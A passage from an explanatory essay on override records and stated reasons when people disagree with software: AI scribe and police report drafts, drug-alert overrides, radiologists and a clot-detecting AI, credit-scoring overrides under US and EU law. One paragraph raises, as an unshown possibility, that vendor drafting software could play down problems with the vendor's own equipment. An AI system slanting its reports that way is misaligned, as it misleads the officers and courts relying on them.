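2. Dictation and handwritten notes help a doctor write that record, and neither law nor long practice makes them part of it.
3. The material an ambient scribe produces on the way to the note is an aid of the same kind.
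4. A patient therefore has no more right to it than to the doctor's jottings.

The point about the signature is largely sound, and COPIC also holds that providers are responsible for whatever they sign, however they created it. But a signature doesn't show who decided to leave out the tight chest. Doctors also probably use the draft as well as the final note. A doctor who finishes twenty notes in the evening may rely on the draft to remember what the first patient said, and may use it to decide the plan.

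Dictation tapes were long wiped after typing, and little was lost because the typed copy kept the doctor's own words. The comparison with an AI draft is weakest on this point, because an ambient scribe's software makes the first choices about what to mention and how to describe it. A doctor who dictates has already made those choices, and the typist adds nothing. EFF gives two police examples. If a report mentions "a threatening gesture", the officer may have seen one or the software may have inferred it from the audio. If a suspect says "yeah" only to show that he is listening, the software may turn it into an admission. An Axon director had compared Draft One to a word processor, whose users need not save every draft. EFF replied that Draft One's text comes from two parties, unlike a report an officer writes alone in a word processor.

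Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a company selling both report-writing software and other police equipment could benefit if drafts played down problems with its equipment. He does not show that any vendor has done this. Saved drafts would be one way to check whether it happens.

SB 524 makes much the same distinction as EFF. It covers software that generates an enhanced narrative from an officer's dictated report, so even dictation falls under the rule once generative AI rewrites it. The statute also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. The medical associations similarly hold that preliminary material does not contain the practitioner's judgement, but they conclude that patients should not have it. California requires the agency to keep the draft because a reader cannot otherwise separate the officer's account from the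 software's.

None of this helps someone in Raphael's position much. A raw recording contains no judgement by the software. The arguments for giving it to her are that it is the best evidence of what was said and that half the words on it are hers, which is never true of a dictation tape. The main arguments against are privacy and cost, which are both more serious for audio than for a page of text.

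Defenders of deletion could make a better comparison with the human scribe, who sits in the room, decides what matters and types a draft for the doctor to correct. Scribes also make judgements that the signer did not make, and few people would demand their first drafts. But people can ask a scribe afterwards what she heard, and her habits affect only the doctors she works for, while one model may write notes for thousands of doctors. Suppose the model leaves out an important symptom in 50 of every 1,000 drafts, and doctors restore 40 of them. An auditor who compares recordings with signed notes will find 10 omissions and put the error rate at 1 percent, although the software's own rate is 5 percent. If the doctors grow tired of checking, omissions in the signed notes could rise fivefold without any change in the software, and a clinic that kept no drafts would not have known how much it relied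 on their corrections.

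## Overrides and the reasons people record for them

Doctors rarely have to explain their corrections to an AI draft, but when they override an alert, they often can't close the window without giving a reason. That reason may explain very little about the override, though later readers of the file will naturally take it as the explanation.

### Three senses of "reason"

Suppose the radiologist who dismissed the flag on the head scan had already dealt with three false alarms that day. She glanced at the bright spot and dismissed the flag because she assumed it was another false alarm. A scan from 2023 shows the same calcification, which would justify her decision even if she never opened that scan. To close the window, she has to pick a reason from a menu, and she picks the top item, "Not clinically significant".

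The three can coincide. If she had compared the two scans, seen no change and typed that, one sentence would have given the reason she acted on, justified the decision and closed the window. But a reader can't tell from the entry alone whether this happened. A colleague can check a justification against the images years later, but can't check whether it was the reason she acted on, and she may not be sure of that herself.

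Medication alerts have the longest record of logged overrides. The software that produces them is older and much simpler than current AI. It checks each drug a doctor prescribes against a list of rules, such as pairs of drugs that interact badly, and displays a warning if a rule applies. But doctors who get these warnings are in a similar position to people who get AI recommendations. They are busy, the warning is often irrelevant, and they have to get past it to finish their work.

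### What prescribers enter to get past a drug alert

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared what prescribers said they would do with what they did. It used alerts issued from 2009 to 2011 in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The alerts warned of drug interactions likely to cause serious injury. Prescribers could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a menu of five. They overrode 60 percent of the 24,849 alerts. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all. They judged 338 of these appropriate, and a pharmacist then searched the patients' records to see whether the prescribers had done what they said they would.

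The reason prescribers chose most often was "Will monitor as recommended". They picked it for 121 of the appropriate overrides, but someone ordered the follow-up test in time in only 43 of those cases (35.5 percent). The time limits ran from three days to twelve weeks, depending on the test. The software let prescribers order follow-up tests when they overrode the alert.

In the 78 cases with missing tests, some prescribers probably meant to order the test but forgot, and some patients may have had it elsewhere. Other prescribers perhaps picked the option because it sounded responsible and closed the window. In any case, a colleague who took the entry to mean that someone was watching the patient would have been wrong nearly two times in three. That error rate might be lower among ordinary prescribers, since the sample consisted of those who overrode most often.

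The most reassuring option in the menu was often unfounded, but "Other" could make a justifiable override look careless. Prescribers chose "Other" 80 times without typing anything. In 70 of those cases, reviewers found a possible reason for the override in the notes, most often that the patient had previously had prescriptions for both drugs together. The reviewers could not know whether that reason had influenced the prescriber.

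Empty entries are also common in a much larger dataset. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh over two and a half years. Doctors overrode 95 percent of them. For 37.7 percent of the overrides, they chose the menu item "No overridden reason selected". For another 43.4 percent, they chose "Physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. So about four in five entries don't explain the override. Doctors could also type a reason, but they did so for fewer than one override in 200, and 68 percent of what they typed was meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

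The doctors' behavior is understandable, since the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered on the wards, and most of the alerts at the two hospitals concerned duplicate drugs. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up nine milligrams of warfarin could set off several duplicate alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79 percent appropriate. The sample included roughly equal numbers of most types of alert, whether common or rare, so the percentage is not an estimate for all 4.2 million overrides. It does show that a doctor can be right to override an alert even when the recorded reason is "CCCC".

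The menu of override reasons determines much of what is recorded. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected 2.8 million overrides from ten US sites, whose menus ranged from 3 reasons to 100. The most common category of reason, a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions, was available at only five sites. Doctors at one hospital could therefore appear more cautious than those at another when only the menus differ. Seven sites offered reasons meant for other kinds of alert, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", which is irrelevant to a drug interaction warning. Users chose such reasons 84,911 times. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one, though they did not measure this.

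In about 53,000 overrides, the recorded reason was an option such as "Defer to pharmacist", which put responsibility on someone or something else. The ordering software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist, so the handover these entries suggest may never have happened.

A better menu can improve the override reasons that prescribers record. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, responded to the complaint that pharmacists often cannot tell what a prescriber's reason means. In a simulation with 20 prescribers, a redesigned menu produced more clinically appropriate reasons than free text did. Pharmacists would probably welcome that, but it is weak evidence that the prescribers reasoned better, because the designers wrote the reasons on the menu, and if a menu lists only good reasons, prescribers will record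 good reasons however they made the decision.

Researchers can also take such entries too literally. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) studied a hospital in Medina where doctors overrode 92 percent of interaction alerts. The doctors chose "will monitor" as the reason for a third of the overrides and "will adjust the dose" for 27 percent. The paper concludes that physicians are ready to deal with the consequences of around 58 percent of the alerts, but the study did not check whether the doctors followed through. If they did so as rarely as in the Boston sample, they monitored about 770 of the 2,168 patients they had said they would monitor.

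The best evidence that stated reasons are useful comes from comments doctors typed when overriding alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Cranky comments*, read samples of the comments on 120 alert rules at a Boston health system and checked whether the complaints were correct. They found 62 rules that were broken and 13 that needed improvement, together more than a quarter of all the rules in use. One alert was supposed to warn that a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors objected with comments such as "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". The alert fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After the repair, the weekly number of alerts fell by half.

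In a comment like that, the reason that moved the doctor is probably also the reason that justified the override. Ranking the rules by how often doctors commented was slightly worse than chance at finding broken ones. Ranking them by the share of comments with angry words did much better, and 16 of the top 20 rules had a fault. The hospital now sends every comment to the staff who maintain the alerts in a daily batch.

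### Whether the overrides were right

A reviewer who finds stated reasons this unreliable might ignore them and judge only whether the override was a good decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Prescribers overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. The appropriate share varied greatly with the type of alert. It ranged from 63 to 100 percent for drug allergies and from 0 to 95 percent for drug interactions. An override rate of 90 percent may therefore mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings, or that the software produces bad ones.

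These judgements do seem to track the risk of harm. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues cite, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. But reviewers typically counted an override as appropriate if the prescriber's stated reason was acceptable under the study's criteria and fitted the chart and the guidelines. A doctor who picks an acceptable reason may therefore be more likely to have the override judged appropriate. Reviewers also relied on the chart, so an override based on something the patient said but nobody wrote down could look like a mistake.

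### Radiologists and an AI system for lung clots

The largest study of disagreement with a modern AI system is *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which concerns pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It followed 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at a large academic health system. About 63,000 of the scans date from after the AI was introduced. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue, displays an orange alert and marks the suspicious region on a preview image. The researchers had no stated reasons for disagreement. They compared the vendor's data on each AI output with the diagnosis in the radiologist's report.

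Radiologists agreed with 84 percent of the system's positive findings and 97 percent of its negative ones. Part of this gap exists because only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so a radiologist who never looked at the AI output would still agree with most of its negative findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret the gap as a greater willingness to accept negative findings. The two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common: in every 1,000 scans, radiologists rejected about 17 positive findings and diagnosed about 16 clots where the system had found none.

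In the first year, radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI-positive findings. By the second year they rejected 12 percent, and the rate then roughly levelled off. The paper offers three possible explanations. Radiologists may have learned from later outcomes that the system was usually right. They may have begun to rely on the system without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Or they may have had an incentive to agree, because missing a clot that the AI had flagged could expose them and the hospital to liability.

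The rejection rate cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose the system flags 100 scans a year, of which 88 show a real clot and 12 are false alarms. In the first year, the radiologists reject all 12 false alarms but also 18 of the real clots. The table shows two possible versions of the second year with the same rejection rate.

| | Flags rejected | False alarms rejected | Real clots rejected | False alarms accepted |
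|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Second year, better judgement | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Second year, more deference | 12 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Rejections in the hospital's log would fall from 30 to 12 whether the radiologists have learned to tell the good flags from the bad ones or have mostly stopped checking. Their errors would fall from 18 to none in the first case and rise to 20 in the second, but a manager could present either one as growing trust in the system. The real figures are even harder to interpret because new sites joined during the study and the vendor improved the interface.

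An average can also hide opposite habits. The vendor's data included how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered the flag. The quarter of radiologists who did this least (for 8 percent of flags) and the quarter who did it most (for 45 percent) both agreed with 81 percent of the positive findings. The two quarters in between agreed more often. Those who did it for 18 percent of flags agreed with 88 percent of the findings, and those who did it for 26 percent agreed with 91 percent. The paper suggests that the radiologists who moved the cursor there least were bypassing the AI, while those who did so most were scrutinising it. If so, many of the disagreements among the least engaged were non-responses, and only the most engaged were overriding the AI in the full sense. Cursor movements are weak evidence, because a radiologist can see an orange alert without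 moving the cursor over it, but the rejection rate alone would not have shown any difference between the two groups.

Later scans give only limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right the first time. Fewer than 4 percent of patients had a second scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first rejected the AI's positive finding, the two agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65 percent of cases and that there was one in 31 percent. Those percentages are consistent with a group of only about 26 patients. Clots can also form or dissolve between scans. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot the first time, they both found one again in only 36 percent of second scans.

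A hospital's override log alone doesn't show how often clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis, or whether they were right to reject it, because it lacks both the clinician's first diagnosis and the true one. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) had both. Clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In 104 of those 499 cases (21 percent), they rejected the AI's diagnosis and either kept their own or chose a third. Only 33 of these 104 final answers were right, compared with 96 percent where they had switched to the AI's diagnosis. Professors rejected the AI's advice twice as often as senior residents, and their rejections were right about equally often (11 of 26, against 14 of 30 for senior residents).

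### Asking for a reason only when someone disagrees

The Boston prescribers had to give a reason when they overrode an alert but not when they cancelled the drug. Most systems that ask for reasons work this way, and the CDS Hooks standard has a place for override reasons but not for reasons to accept. Wright and colleagues list four purposes of asking. Three are to document that the prescriber knew of the risk, to inform colleagues such as pharmacists, and to collect data for improving the alerts. The fourth is to influence prescribers by making them justify themselves, which deliberately adds effort to overriding an alert.

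People look for ways to avoid the effort of giving a reason. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with kidney disease and recommended blood-pressure drugs and tests. Doctors had to choose a justification to override the alert, but not to accept it or click "remind me next visit". They overrode 60 percent of the alerts and postponed 15 percent, some of them at visit after visit. Samal and colleagues say that doctors may have postponed alerts because they lacked time, but may also have done so to avoid giving a justification.

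Acceptance was just as hard to interpret. When a doctor clicked "accept", the recommended orders went into a basket and the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors did so only about a third of the time. In four cases a doctor seems to have signed an order by mistake. One patient wrote in to ask about losartan, a drug that had appeared on their medication list but that they had never taken.

In some overrides, the doctor agreed with the alert. Doctors typed "done" or "already discussed" because they had dealt with the problem before the alert appeared. Wright and colleagues counted nearly 12,000 overrides of this kind, with reasons such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug". Some of the systems they studied did not let prescribers stop the older drug from within the alert, so prescribers had to override the alert before they could follow its advice.

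There is a reasonable case for asking doctors to give reasons only when they disagree with a recommendation. Overriding a recommendation based on good evidence needs more explanation than following it, and doctors have little time to explain either. The time needed to ask about agreements too depends on the system. In Riyadh, where doctors overrode 95 percent of alerts, it would have added only about 5 percent more questions. Radiologists and the clot-detecting AI agreed on about 967 of every 1,000 scans, so the same policy there would require 1,000 reasons instead of 33. Even if the hospital asked only about positive findings, it would collect 107 reasons instead of 17, and many would probably be meaningless entries such as "CCCC".

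But the saving leaves the record incomplete. One radiologist might reject a flag, enter "motion artefact" as the reason and miss a clot. Another might accept a false alarm without checking it, and the patient would take blood thinners for months unnecessarily. Both may have been equally careless, but a reviewer can criticise only the first radiologist's reason, because the second recorded none. If radiologists notice this, agreeing with the AI becomes safer for them, whatever they think of the scan.

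A worse problem is that requiring a reason can make the record undercount disagreements. Suppose a radiologist has real doubts about 20 of 100 flags. Late in a shift, she enters reasons for rejecting 12 and lets the other 8 go because she isn't sure enough to argue. Her file now contains 12 disagreements and 88 agreements. Even if all 12 reasons are true, the record understates how often she disagreed. A department that introduced a compulsory reason box could see rejections fall without any change in what its radiologists believed. Measuring how strongly such boxes affect decisions requires experiments, such as a trial that made doctors justify antibiotic prescriptions. The override codes that lenders use may undercount disagreements in the same way.

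When only overrides need a reason, each override entry may be honest, but counting the entries is not a reliable way to count disagreements. Requiring a reason for agreement would help only a little, since "agree with AI" would soon become as routine as "Physician approved override". A first judgement saved before the AI's output appears is harder to fake. The ear study recorded one for every image, so its count of disagreements included the 395 in which clinicians then deferred to the AI. An ordinary override log would have contained only the other 104, in which clinicians kept their own judgement.

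## Credit decisions: overrides and reasons for refusal

Lenders, like hospitals, tend to ask staff for a reason only when staff override the software's recommendation. But banks count both approvals that the software recommended refusing and refusals that it recommended approving, and US law entitles every refused applicant to specific reasons. The loan officer in the van case may therefore give a reason twice, as a code in the bank's override log and as a phrase in a letter to the applicant.

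### From score to decision

A traditional scoring model, or scorecard, awards points for facts such as the applicant's debts, past repayments and time in the same job. The lender compares the total with a cutoff. A manual for examiners at the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, defines the cutoff as the point below which a bank will not extend credit and at or above which it will (FDIC, 2024). Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cutoff and send every applicant who falls within it to a loan officer. Lenders also set policy rules that apply whatever the score, such as a ban on lending to anyone with a bankruptcy in the past year. A machine-learning model changes how the lender calculates the score, but the other steps stay much the same.

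If a higher score means a safer applicant, refusing someone above the cutoff is a high-side override, and approving someone below it is a low-side override. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the regulator of national banks, recommended two formulas:

- High-side override rate = refusals above the cutoff ÷ all applicants above the cutoff
- Low-side override rate = approvals below the cutoff ÷ all applicants below the cutoff

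The guidance divided overrides by their cause. A policy override applies a special rule for certain applications, an informational override relies on facts the model lacks, and an intuitive override rests on a "gut feeling". The van refusal was informational, because the model had no data on the odd payslips. A policy override may involve no individual judgement, so a bank's count of overrides can include refusals that a rule triggered before any officer saw the score.

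The OCC wanted banks to track overrides by reason, so that managers could check whether the overrides complied with policy and how the loans performed. Managers can check performance only for loans the bank made. Suppose officers approve 100 applicants below the cutoff and 12 of them default, against 4 in every 100 just above it. The bank then has evidence that its officers were too generous. But it can't find out whether the woman would have repaid the van loan, because it never made that loan. The FDIC describes reject inferencing, which estimates how refused applicants would have performed, but the estimate depends on assumptions about whether they would have repaid.

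A bank can also change its override rate by choosing where to measure from. The OCC objected when banks with a review band, for example scores from 190 to 210, left everyone inside it out of their override figures. Suppose 300 applicants score below 190 and officers approve 6 of them, while 100 score inside the band and officers approve 50. The bank would report a low-side override rate of 2 percent. The rate is 56 out of 400, or 14 percent, when measured from the top of the band, as the OCC recommended.

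### A gap between two groups

Suppose 1,000 applicants score above a bank's cutoff, 800 from ethnic group A and 200 from group B, and the bank refuses 64 of them. The high-side override rate is 6.4 percent overall, but it differs greatly between the two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants above the cutoff | 800 | 200 |
| Refused anyway | 40 (5%) | 24 (12%) |
| Coded "policy rule" | 16 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
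| Coded "income not verified" | 16 (2%) | 14 (7%) |
| Coded "other" | 8 (1%) | 6 (3%) |

At group A's rate, the bank would have refused 10 people in group B instead of 24. If both groups had the same underlying refusal rate, a gap this wide would occur only about once in a thousand times. But the gap doesn't show that anyone treated similar applicants differently.

An examiner would probably then ask how far above the cutoff the applicants were. Suppose 50 applicants in group A and 100 in group B scored within ten points above it. If the bank refused 10 of the 50 and 20 of the 100, it refused 20 percent of each group. Among applicants further above the cutoff, it would then have refused 30 of 750 in group A and 4 of 100 in group B, or 4 percent of each. The whole gap in refusal rates would be due to a larger share of group B's applicants being near the cutoff, though the examiner might still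 ask why the bank refused a fifth of the applicants who had narrowly passed.

If the gap persists among people with similar scores, the examiner can use the codes to decide what to investigate. Policy rules account for 2 percent in both groups, so they don't contribute to the gap. Of the seven percentage points between the groups, five come from "income not verified" and two from "other".

The override log can't show whether officers applied the income code even-handedly, because it lists only the people they refused. The examiner also needs records of the applicants whose income nobody could verify but whom the officers approved. The log omits them because approving someone above the cutoff is not an override. A log with 16 of these refusals in group A and 14 in group B is consistent with very different refusal rates. If 32 applicants in group A and 28 in group B had unverified income, officers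 refused half of those applicants in each group. If the numbers were 80 and 20, officers refused 20 percent of them in group A and 70 percent in group B.

OCC examiners therefore compared individual files. They might compare group B applicants whom the bank had refused despite good scores with group A applicants whom it had approved with similar scores, and judge whether the refused applicants were as well qualified. They could also start from low-side overrides, where the bank had approved applicants below the cutoff. If a bank approves such applicants from group A as "long-standing customers" but refuses group B applicants with the same scores, its high-side override rate would not reveal the problem.

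Some unequal treatment never produces an override. The OCC warned of officers who help some applicants improve their qualifications and not others. If an officer calls a group A applicant about a missing payslip but scores a group B application as it stands, the group B applicant may fail. Analysts may also be unsure which group an applicant belongs to. Outside mortgages, Regulation B, the main federal rule on fair lending, generally bars lenders from asking about race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

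### The letter to the applicant

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also requires a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse action notice within 30 days, with either specific reasons or a statement that the applicant may request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

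The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, requires in its official interpretation that lenders give the principal reasons for a refusal and that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It cannot merely write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards.

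When a credit decision involves both a score and an officer's review, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she failed the scoring stage, the refusal letter must give factors that the model scored. If she passed it and an officer then refused her, the letter must give factors that the officer reviewed, even if the model had also used them. If her score fell into a middle band and an officer refused her after a review, the reasons must come from both stages.

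"Unable to verify income" is therefore the right kind of reason for refusing the van loan, and it is a standard phrase on Regulation B's sample form. The letter need not mention that the model would have approved the applicant, that the figures didn't add up, or that the phone went unanswered. The last two details could be more useful to her than the standard phrase, though, because she could respond by sending bank statements or a better number for her employer.

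An intuitive override is harder to explain in a refusal letter because an officer with only a bad feeling has no factor to name. The bank's log may accept "officer's judgement" as a code, but it is too vague for the applicant. The officer must either work out what prompted the feeling or pick a plausible reason from the form. A reason picked that way is no more reliable than a doctor's "will monitor". If the log says "other" and the letter says "length of employment", a reviewer should ask whether the letter gives the real reason.

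Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it, and the notice with its reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for most business loans. A lender that learns it is under investigation must keep these records until the matter ends. The rule does not mention model scores or override codes. A score that the officer considered is fairly clearly information used in the evaluation, but a bank could argue that a score the officer never saw, or a code the officer entered afterwards, is not. ECOA gives an applicant five years to sue, so a lender may lawfully delete the file almost three years before that period ends.

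### Reasons when a model refuses

If the applicant's score is below the cutoff, the lender has to derive the reasons for refusal from the model. With a scorecard this takes only subtraction, but the official interpretation accepts more than one method. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who narrowly passed, or with the average among all applicants.

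Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for the length of her credit history and 30 for her level of debt. Applicants who barely passed averaged 40 and 45, so she is 20 points short on history and 15 on debt, which makes history her weaker factor. All applicants averaged 42 and 60, which puts her 22 points short on history and 30 on debt, so debt is weaker. In a model with dozens of factors, the choice of comparison can determine which four reasons the lender gives her for the refusal.

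A machine-learning model may have no fixed number of points for each factor, because the effect of one can depend on another. Suppose a model gives a score of 100 to someone with a long credit history and low debt, 90 if one of the two is bad, and 50 if both are. To explain a score of 50, the lender can replace the applicant's bad factors with good ones, one at a time. The first replacement adds 40 points and the second adds 10, whichever factor comes first. Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory, average the results over every possible order and assign 25 points to each factor. This is a reasonable way to divide the 50 points, but the applicant can't tell from it that fixing either problem alone would raise her score to 90, which might be enough for approval.

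In a 2022 circular setting out its reading of the law, the consumer bureau said that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their models were too complex to explain, and could not use a model that prevented them from doing so. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest phrase on the sample form. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

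CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's notice that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", but the bureau also decided not to enforce or rely on the withdrawn documents. The circulars were the government's plainest statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from complying. However, they interpreted requirements that were already in ECOA and Regulation B, which still apply to a lender whose model nobody can explain.

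### Federal changes in 2026

A 2026 change to Regulation B affects the comparison of groups A and B. The regulation used to contain an "effects test", which dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under this test for disparate impact, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless the lender could justify it. A final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the test and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

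The amended regulation has applied since July 21. Fair-housing groups and two firms sued in Washington, D.C., but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The consumer bureau had already told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims by August.

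Suppose the bank refused everyone with less than two years in the same job, and this rule caused all of group B's extra refusals. Under the effects test, the bank might have had to justify the rule. Under the amended regulation, a claim based on the gap also needs evidence that the bank meant to exclude group B. But if officers refused 70 percent of group B's applicants with unverified income and 20 percent of group A's, they may have treated similar people differently because of their ethnicity, which ECOA still forbids. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015.

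National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) describes the change as shifting risk from statistical outcomes to how lenders make and document decisions. That would make override files more important as evidence. If a bank follows the score for every applicant, examiners have little unequal treatment to look for, but when staff override the score, examiners can compare each override with other decisions.

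Yet in the same month the bank regulators dropped most of their written advice on tracking overrides. OCC (2011), in guidance developed with the Federal Reserve, had told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. Under that guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, suggested that the model needed revision. On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced that text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which doesn't mention overrides. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring its performance, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices.

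OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 guidance, including its override formulas and its method for comparing files. The regulators plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI. The scoring chapter of the FDIC's credit-card manual, which dates from 2007, directs examiners to review the number and types of overrides and to verify that managers track them. A bank will need these figures anyway if it wants to know whether its officers make better decisions than its model.

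### When the score is the decision

In the United States, a refused credit applicant is entitled to reasons whether a model or a person made the decision. In the EU, an applicant's rights depend more on whether the decision was automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

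SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave only a general account, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that applicants would otherwise get no explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

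On February 27, 2025, the court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer as not creditworthy. The court held that the agency must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. Showing how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

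An explanation such as "with two missed payments instead of four, you would have passed" is much more useful than the phrase "length of residence" that Regulation B allows. But the van applicant might be worse off in Europe. The officer refused her despite a high score, so the lender did not draw strongly on the score. She would therefore probably have no right under these rulings to an explanation of the score's logic. She could still request her personal data, which should include the score.

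A lender that has a person review every refusal and logs the review may still fall under Article 22 if its decisions draw strongly on the score. The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", but the low-side override rate, the share of applicants below the cutoff whom reviewers approve, is useful evidence. Suppose two lenders each log a human review of 1,000 applicants below the cutoff, and one approves 5 while the other approves 150. At the first lender, the result matched the score in 99.5 percent of these cases, much as in the SCHUFA case, so 1,000 log entries with a name and a time would do little to show that people were deciding. The second lender has better evidence that its reviewers could and did disagree with the score.

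The rate is no more conclusive here than it was for the radiologists, since the second lender's reviewers may have approved only people whom a policy rule required them to approve. A log of what each reviewer examined besides the score would be stronger evidence. However, a credit agency's duties depend on how lenders use its score, and the lenders keep the logs. The agency therefore needs a lender's records to show that its score was only advice, and an applicant who disputes this needs them too.

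EU law also provides for review after a refusal. The revised consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, lets consumers whose creditworthiness was assessed by automated means ask for a person to explain the assessment and reconsider the decision. If lenders record the outcomes of these reviews, they will learn how often a person reverses a refusal when the applicant asks for a review, but this may be a poor guide to how often the score was wrong about applicants who didn't ask. The EU AI Act separately sets rules for the logs of credit-scoring systems.

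## Public agencies: risk scores and overrides in case files

Public officials must often give reasons for their decisions, because courts can review what they do and people need to know the grounds of a decision to challenge it. These rules are often much broader than the single statute that requires US lenders to give refused applicants reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not cut off someone's welfare payments without a hearing, and that the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence behind them. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and court rulings impose one for many kinds of decision.

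Courts also tend to hold officials to the reasons in the file. Under a US rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and the agency's lawyers cannot supply better ones later. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada treated a junior immigration officer's notes as the reasons for refusing a woman's request to stay in the country. It overturned the refusal because the notes gave an impression of bias. An official whose decision goes to judicial review can usually add much less to the record than a doctor in a malpractice suit, who can testify about what she was thinking. A court may therefore never learn of a score that influenced the official's decision but is not in the file.

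The duty to give reasons mostly covers final decisions, but agencies often use risk scores earlier, to choose whom to investigate. A public agency's files are also not necessarily open to the public. Judges usually pass sentence in open court, but child-welfare files are confidential, and even the family may see only part of them.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

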